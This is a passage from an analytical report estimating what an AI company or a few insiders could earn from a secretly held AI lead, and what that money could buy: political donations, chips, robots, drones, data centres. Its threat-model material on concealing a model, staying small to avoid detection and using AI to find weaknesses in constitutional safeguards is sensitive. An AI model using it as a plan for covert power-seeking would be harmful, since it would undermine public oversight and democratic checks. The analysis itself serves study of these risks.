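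Fairshake probably gained influence in a similar way. It spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, who lost in 2024. Congress passed a law favourable to the industry the following year. Some politicians may have wanted to avoid becoming the next target, but we can't attribute either result to the money, because Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump won easily and the industry had other supporters in Washington.

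Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes the outcome. A campaign's expected value is the increase in the policy's chance of passing multiplied by the policy's value to the company. A $5 million campaign that raised the chance of a $10 billion benefit by 0.1 percentage points would have an expected value of $10 million. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) found that lobbying by US energy companies had a very small effect on whether policies passed, but its average return was more than 130%.

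Some reported returns on lobbying are far higher. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) calculated that companies saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for a temporary tax cut in 2004. But that campaign succeeded, and many others get nothing. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak connection between a side's resources and its success. On most of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years.

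An AI developer with a secret lead would therefore get the best value from a narrow request that few people oppose, such as faster permits for a data centre. A major law, such as one limiting its competitors, would require allies and public support, and the developer's lead would probably end before Congress voted.

### Chip factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a figure of about $150 billion over five years. Before TSMC expanded its plans for Arizona in 2025, it expected to spend more than $65 billion on three factories there, or about $22 billion each.

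TSMC began building the first of these factories in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that chip factories around the world took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. US factories built in the 2010s took about 918 days, roughly two and a half years. Even a factory built in the average time would open long after a one-year lead had ended.

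More money wouldn't help much, because the most advanced chip factories all need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each one costs about $200 million or more, and ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. At the end of 2025, ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than its sales for the year. A newcomer would also need thousands of engineers with experience that few people outside TSMC, Samsung and Intel have.

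A secret AI might help design chips or improve a production process, but its owner would still have to wait for a chip factory to be built and equipped. During the lead, the owner would have to buy chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

### Robots, drones and armed forces

A buyer could get a few hundred humanoid robots quite quickly. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000, so 10,000 would cost $160 million at that price. The research firm Omdia estimated that all manufacturers together shipped only about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Output has probably grown since, but an order for 10,000 would still take a large part of the industry's capacity. Basic models like the G1 also can't do most factory or household work reliably.

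Industrial robot arms are easier to buy in large numbers. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A typical arm costs tens of thousands of dollars, and fitting it into a production line can easily cost as much again. Installation and programming often take most of the time, and a better AI could help most with those steps.

Small drones are cheap too. Ukraine makes millions of them and pays around $500 for a simple attack drone. The US military's Drone Dominance programme budgeted about $1 billion for roughly 300,000 drones over two years, or about $3,300 each. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $330 million. A large military drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper costs around $30 million.

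Governments control who can have armed drones. Manufacturers sell them to states, and US companies need a licence to export them. A private developer can buy thousands of civilian drones, but these are unarmed, and aviation rules limit where the developer can fly them. The law is therefore a much bigger obstacle than money for anyone outside a government who wants a drone force.

A successful AI company can raise as much money as a mid-sized state spends on defence in a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in 2024 military spending was about $12 billion in Sweden and $23 billion in the Netherlands. A company with $131 billion in cash could in principle cover Sweden's military spending for more than ten years. But it couldn't buy an equivalent army with that money, because Sweden's army depends on trained soldiers, bases, stockpiles and legal authority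 that the country has built up over decades.

Even states with money and legal authority have to wait for weapons. In August 2022, Poland ordered 180 tanks from South Korea for about $3.4 billion. The first ten arrived within four months, which was exceptionally fast, but the full order took until 2025. South Korea already had a working production line, and a new design would have taken much longer.

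### Buying something that already exists

Buying an existing business can save years of construction. In October 2025, a group of investors that included BlackRock and Nvidia agreed to buy the data-centre company Aligned for about $40 billion, and expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2026. Even a wait of several months is longer than most of the leads that top AI developers have recently held over each other.

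Large US takeovers normally have to wait at least 30 days for a competition review, and deals that involve foreign buyers or military suppliers may need further approval. The seller, lenders and regulators will also want to know where the money came from. A developer with a well-known business can explain this easily, but insiders with a sudden fortune would find it harder, and an honest answer could reveal the secret lead.

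Shares in a listed company are much quicker to buy, but a small stake gives very little control. TSMC is worth more than $1 trillion, so $1 billion would buy less than 0.1% of it. The holder would get a small share of the profits and votes, but no priority access to chips.

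## Estimates for lead windows of seven weeks to a year

After a year, a large AI company that used a secret lead to trade as well as the best hedge fund on record might have about $4 billion left to spend after wages, running costs and tax. That includes income from some software sales and contract work. A few insiders who started with $10 million might have about $25 million, even if their businesses grew as fast as some of the most successful recent start-ups. These figures are original calculations from trading and sales records, not published forecasts. They assume that the ventures succeed, and one that failed could earn nothing or lose the money invested.

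### Three routes and four windows

The first table is for a company with plenty of cash, skilled staff and a well-known name. The trading figures are gains after direct trading costs, and the others are total sales. All are before wages, computing costs and tax.

| Route and case | Assumptions | Seven weeks | Four months | Seven months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, low | $1 billion at Medallion's 63.3% a year, from day one | $70 million | $180 million | $330 million | $630 million |
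| Trading, middle | $10 billion at the same rate | $0.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Trading, high | Jane Street's 2025 revenue of $39.6 billion a year, from day one | $5.3 billion | $13 billion | $23 billion | $40 billion |
| Software, low | Launches after two months at $10 million in annualised revenue, doubles every three months | $0 | $2 million | $8 million | $33 million |
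| Software, middle | Launches after one month at $100 million, doubles every 2.5 months | $6 million | $39 million | $130 million | $600 million |
| Software, high | Launches after one month at $500 million, doubles every 2.5 months | $28 million | $195 million | $640 million | $3.0 billion |
| Contract work, low | Starts after two months at $1 million, doubles every 1.9 months | $0 | $0.2 million | $1 million | $9 million |
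| Contract work, middle | Starts after two months at $20 million, doubles every 2.5 months | $0 | $4 million | $18 million | $90 million |
| Contract work, high | Starts after one month at $100 million, doubles every 2.5 months | $6 million | $39 million | $130 million | $600 million |

Trading brings in most of the money in every window, mainly because a company can invest $10 billion on the first day but can't acquire thousands of customers that quickly.

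The middle trading case uses Medallion's long-run return. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, estimate that the original money grew by only about 32% a year, since the fund paid out much of its later profit. This makes little difference over a year or less, because only the profit on the money invested matters over that period. Their table of fund sizes shows that Medallion made between $5.7 billion and $8.9 billion a year from 2010 to 2018, with about $10 billion in the fund. The estimate of $6.3 billion is slightly below the fund's average of $7.1 billion.

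The middle case is still very ambitious, since an AI company with no trading history would earn about as much in its first year as Citadel Securities did in 2025. Citadel Securities earned about $6.5 billion before interest, tax and depreciation that year, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Medallion started with $20 million and first made more than $1 billion in a year in 2000, its thirteenth year.

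The 2.5-month doubling time for software is Anthropic's pace in the first seven months of 2026. Claude Code's actual sales over seven and twelve months fall between the middle and high cases. By the end of the year, annualised revenue in the high case reaches $10.6 billion. That would be about 6% of the generative AI market, which was worth about $175 billion a year in June 2026, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI.

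The high software case may assume that revenue grows too fast for too long. Epoch AI found that after Anthropic's revenue reached $1 billion, it grew tenfold per year, doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI's grew only 3.4-fold per year. If the product's growth slowed to Anthropic's pace after reaching $1 billion, its first-year sales would be $1.9 billion instead of $3.0 billion.

Contract work is less likely to run out of demand. Even in the high case, contract revenue ends the year at 0.13% of worldwide spending on IT services. But at Accenture's revenue per employee, the AI would be doing the work of about 24,000 people, and the company would have to persuade clients to hand over that much work in eleven months.

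### What a few insiders could earn

Insiders would have much less money to trade with and no established name. This table assumes that they start with $10 million and that both businesses open on the first day:

| Route | Seven weeks | Four months | Seven months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading at Medallion's rate | $0.7 million | $1.8 million | $3.3 million | $6.3 million |
| Software that sells as fast as Lovable's | $0.6 million | $3 million | $14 million | $69 million |
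| Contract work that grows as fast as Mercor's | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | $3 million | $18 million |

Software is the best route for insiders in every window except the shortest. But Lovable's sales are exceptional, so a typical result would be much lower.

Some insiders have far more than $10 million, at least on paper. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and ended its first trading day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A 0.1% stake would be worth about $1.75 billion. Employees usually have to wait months after a listing to sell, but an insider who raised $1 billion by selling shares could make about $630 million in a year at Medallion's rate. As a trader, that insider would be in the same position as the company in the low case.

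### What remains after wages, costs and tax

Jane Street paid its staff $9.38 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). That was 24% of its trading revenue. A company trading with a secret AI model would need fewer people, but the few who knew about the model could demand high pay to stay. If staff received the same 24% and US federal corporate tax took 21% of the rest, the company would keep about 60% of its trading gains.

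Investors in Medallion paid more than that in fees. CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research* puts the fund's average yearly return at 66.1% before fees and 39.2% after, so fees took about two-fifths of the return.

For software and contract work, suppose that half of sales goes on computing, staff and marketing. After corporate tax, the company would keep about 40%. A company with large past losses might owe little tax and keep more. Insiders could lose about half of their profits to federal and state income tax in a place like California. These assumptions give the following totals:

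| Money left to spend | Seven weeks | Four months | Seven months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, low | $40 million | $110 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| Company, middle | $410 million | $1.1 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Company, high | $3.2 billion | $8.0 billion | $14 billion | $25 billion |
| Insiders with $10 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | $6 million | $25 million |

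The insiders could lose all of their estimated profits if they used their employer's model without permission, because the employer could sue for the money. They could also face prosecution if they traded on confidential information from the company or its customers.

### Why the routes don't simply add up

The totals above add the three routes together, as if each had all the chips and people it needed. In reality, they would compete. If *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* are the megawatts of computing used for trading, software and contract work, and *X* is the amount available, the company can earn at most

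*E₁*(*x₁*) + *E₂*(*x₂*) + *E₃*(*x₃*), where *x₁* + *x₂* + *x₃* ≤ *X*.

Under the best plan, the company assigns each extra megawatt to the route where it would earn most, until a megawatt would earn more from ordinary customers or be more useful for research.

Customers already pay a lot for the computing power that a trading operation would use. At Anthropic's top rate of $50 million in revenue per megawatt, taking 100 megawatts away from customers for a year would cost the company $5 billion in sales, most of the $6.3 billion gain from trading in the middle case. At about 127 megawatts, the lost sales would cancel out the gain.

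The same test applies to software. A private product that brought in $50 million per megawatt would add nothing to what the company could earn by selling access at Anthropic's top rate. A finished program could bring in much more per megawatt because it needs few chips after development.

Computing would be a serious constraint only if the ventures grew very large. In the high cases, software and contract work reach combined annualized sales of $12.7 billion by the end of the year. At Anthropic's recent ratio of computing costs to revenue, they would need about $7.5 billion of computing a year. That is nearly a fifth of the company's current spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $40 billion a year. In the middle cases, they would need less than 4% of that spending.

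New capacity wouldn't arrive fast enough to remove the problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Sales in the middle and high cases double in less than half that time.

Renting more computing power at short notice would be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the cost of Anthropic's short-term computing in the third quarter at $5 billion. The company in the middle case would keep less than that from a full year of using its secret lead.

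A developer's own researchers would also want the chips. Epoch AI estimates that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month.

The same small group of trusted people would also have to work on all three routes. An engineer who spent a month connecting the model to financial markets couldn't spend that month building a product. If a client or regulator discovered the model through one route, the company might lose income from all three.

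### What it costs to keep the model secret

For a successful AI company, the largest cost of keeping the model secret would probably be lost sales. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026. If computing took 59 cents of every extra dollar of sales, the same share as in Anthropic's third quarter, a release would have to raise sales by about 19% for a year to match the $6.3 billion from the middle trading case. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, though one new model wouldn't account for all of that.

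To match the high trading case, the release would have to more than double sales. Secrecy would therefore be much more attractive if the company could make as much as Jane Street.

A venture that wanted to avoid attention would also have to stay smaller than its most profitable size. For trading, the square-root law shows how much this would cost. If the trader's orders are a fraction *f* of their most profitable size, the trader earns

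3*f* − 2*f*^1.5

of the maximum profit. Orders at half the best size earn 79% of it, orders at a quarter earn 50%, and orders at a tenth earn 24%. Staying small would cost a software company more, since sales usually grow through advertising, recommendations and a familiar name.

Someone might discover the model anyway. If the chance of this is *h* per month and discovery stops all further earnings, a steady income over *L* months will on average produce only as much as

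(1 − e^(−*hL*)) / *h*

months of income without that risk. With a risk of 10% a month, chosen purely for illustration, a year of trading would on average produce seven months' income. The middle software case would lose more, about 60% of its first-year sales, because so much of its income comes late in the year.

If caution held orders to a quarter of their best size and the risk of discovery was 10% a month, the expected gain from a year of trading in the middle case would fall from $6.3 billion to about $1.8 billion, before wages, tax and lost sales.

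### What the money would buy

This table uses the amounts left after wages, costs and tax, but doesn't subtract the costs of secrecy or lost sales. It shows the shortest of the four windows in which the money would cover each purchase, using the lower end of the price range where there is one:

| Purchase | Price | Company, low | Company, middle | Company, high | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
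| 10,000 basic humanoid robots | $160 million | Seven months | Seven weeks | Seven weeks | Not within a year |
| Matching the largest US political donor of 2024 | $290 million | Twelve months | Seven weeks | Seven weeks | Not within a year |
| 100,000 small attack drones | $330 million | Twelve months | Seven weeks | Seven weeks | Not within a year |
| A frontier training run | $500 million | Not within a year | Four months | Seven weeks | Not within a year |
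| A year's rental of a large cluster | $11 billion | Not within a year | Not within a year | Seven months | Not within a year |
| A mid-sized state's military spending for a year | $12 billion | Not within a year | Not within a year | Seven months | Not within a year |
| An advanced chip factory | $20 billion | Not within a year | Not within a year | Twelve months | Not within a year |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | $35 billion | Not within a year | Not within a year | Not within a year | Not within a year |

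Delivery times and legal limits would still apply. A chip factory would open long after the lead had ended, and a private buyer couldn't get armed drones at any of these prices.

The company could afford very large political donations much sooner than large amounts of compute. In the middle case, it could match the biggest donor of 2024 after seven weeks, but after a year it could pay for only about four and a half months of an $11 billion cluster. This is mainly because a billion dollars is an enormous political donation but a minor computing contract. Political spending wouldn't necessarily bring proportionally more power, because even very large campaigns often fail to change many votes.

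Anthropic already has $131 billion in cash, enough to cover any single purchase in the table. Extra earnings of $4.1 billion would pay for about five weeks of Anthropic's current computing, or about one month of OpenAI's in 2026, based on the $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on compute that year.

Investors are also a faster source of money. Anthropic's November share sale raised $81 billion, according to The Straits Times, more than three times what the company in the high case would keep after a year. Lenders finance developers and suppliers that can promise years of payments, such as the ten-year leases that Epoch AI describes at the Lake Mariner data-centre site, but secret profits couldn't support a loan like that.

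The money would matter more to insiders, but it would buy less. After four months they would have $2 million, slightly more than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. After a year they would have $25 million, which would match Meta's lobbying spending in 2024 or pay for a significant contribution to a political committee. It could instead buy about 1,500 basic humanoid robots, or four racks of advanced AI chips with a share of the building and power equipment. A frontier data centre has thousands of racks, so $25 million would make much more difference in politics than in compute.

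### Which assumptions matter most

Because trading dominates the company's totals, the uncertainty in them comes mostly from trading. This table starts with the middle estimate of $1.8 billion over four months and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Trading edge: half or double Medallion's | $0.2 billion | $14 billion |
| Lead window: seven weeks or twelve months | $0.7 billion | $6.3 billion |
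| Market conditions: Medallion's return in 2003 or 2008 | $1.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Capital: $1 billion instead of $10 billion | $0.2 billion | – |
| Set-up time: three months instead of none | $0.4 billion | – |
| Computing: 100 megawatts taken from top-paying customers instead of idle chips | $0.1 billion | – |

The model's trading skill has the largest effect on the estimates, because profit grows with the cube of the edge. The higher figure also requires four times as much capital as the lower one. A model with no edge would do worse than the lower figure, because it would lose money on trading costs.

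We can't tell from the available tests how likely a secret model would be to match Medallion. If the chance were one in ten and the company otherwise broke even, the expected gain over four months would be $180 million, before wages and tax. Uncertainty about the model's skill can therefore, by itself, reduce the middle estimate to the low one.

Profits would also depend on market conditions. Medallion made 44% in 2003 and 152% in 2008, during the financial crisis, according to Guo and Liu. A company can't choose when its lead will occur, so luck could change its profits by a factor of almost three.

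Set-up time matters most in short windows. If the company needed a month to get data, accounts and trading systems ready, it would lose more than 60% of its expected profit from a seven-week lead but only about 10% from a one-year lead.

The estimate of insiders' trading profits depends most on their starting capital. Someone with $1 billion would earn 100 times as much as someone with $10 million at the same rate of return. Growth matters more in contract work, where first-year sales would fall from $18 million to about $5 million if revenue doubled every three months instead of every 1.9 months.

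### How the total could be much higher

Superhuman trading skill could earn far more than the high case. Jane Street's revenue nearly quadrupled in two years, so past records aren't a reliable upper limit.

Trading firms that aren't banks took in $114 billion in 2025, up 45% from the year before, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Jane Street earned about a third of that. If a secret model doubled all of Jane Street's edges, the cube rule would predict revenue of about $317 billion a year, nearly three times what all these firms took in in 2025. The rule would probably stop holding before revenue got that high, because losing traders would offer worse prices.

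Even if the model earned the full $114 billion, which would be extraordinary, the company would keep about $68 billion after wages and tax. That would pay for nearly two one-gigawatt data centres at the lowest cost estimate, and is about half of what Anthropic already has in cash.

Superhuman trading skill would make a much bigger difference to insiders. In the earlier example, a 2% daily return turned $10 million into about $1.5 billion in a year. After tax, that is more than twice what the biggest donor of 2024 spent. But 2% a day compounds to about 14,600% a year, and no known record comes close. Medallion's best year returned 152%.

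A company could earn more if its lead widened, even if its model started at an ordinary professional level. If the model started with Medallion's edge and that edge grew by 10% a month, monthly profit would grow by a third each month under the cube rule. The first-year total would be about $48 billion instead of $6.3 billion. By the last month, the company would need about $81 billion of trading capital, which Anthropic could provide but few other companies could. The improvement would make little difference in a seven-week window.

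Using AI to widen the lead is probably the most plausible way for a company to earn tens of billions of dollars from a secret lead, because AI already speeds up AI research. But that would require many of the same chips and researchers as the trading operation, and a growing lead could be worth more to the company than the trading profits.

A sufficiently capable model could also provide some kinds of power directly. Forethought points out, for example, that it could help a small group find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Insiders with such a model might not need to hire campaign strategists or lawyers, so even $25 million could have more political effect for them than for an ordinary donor.
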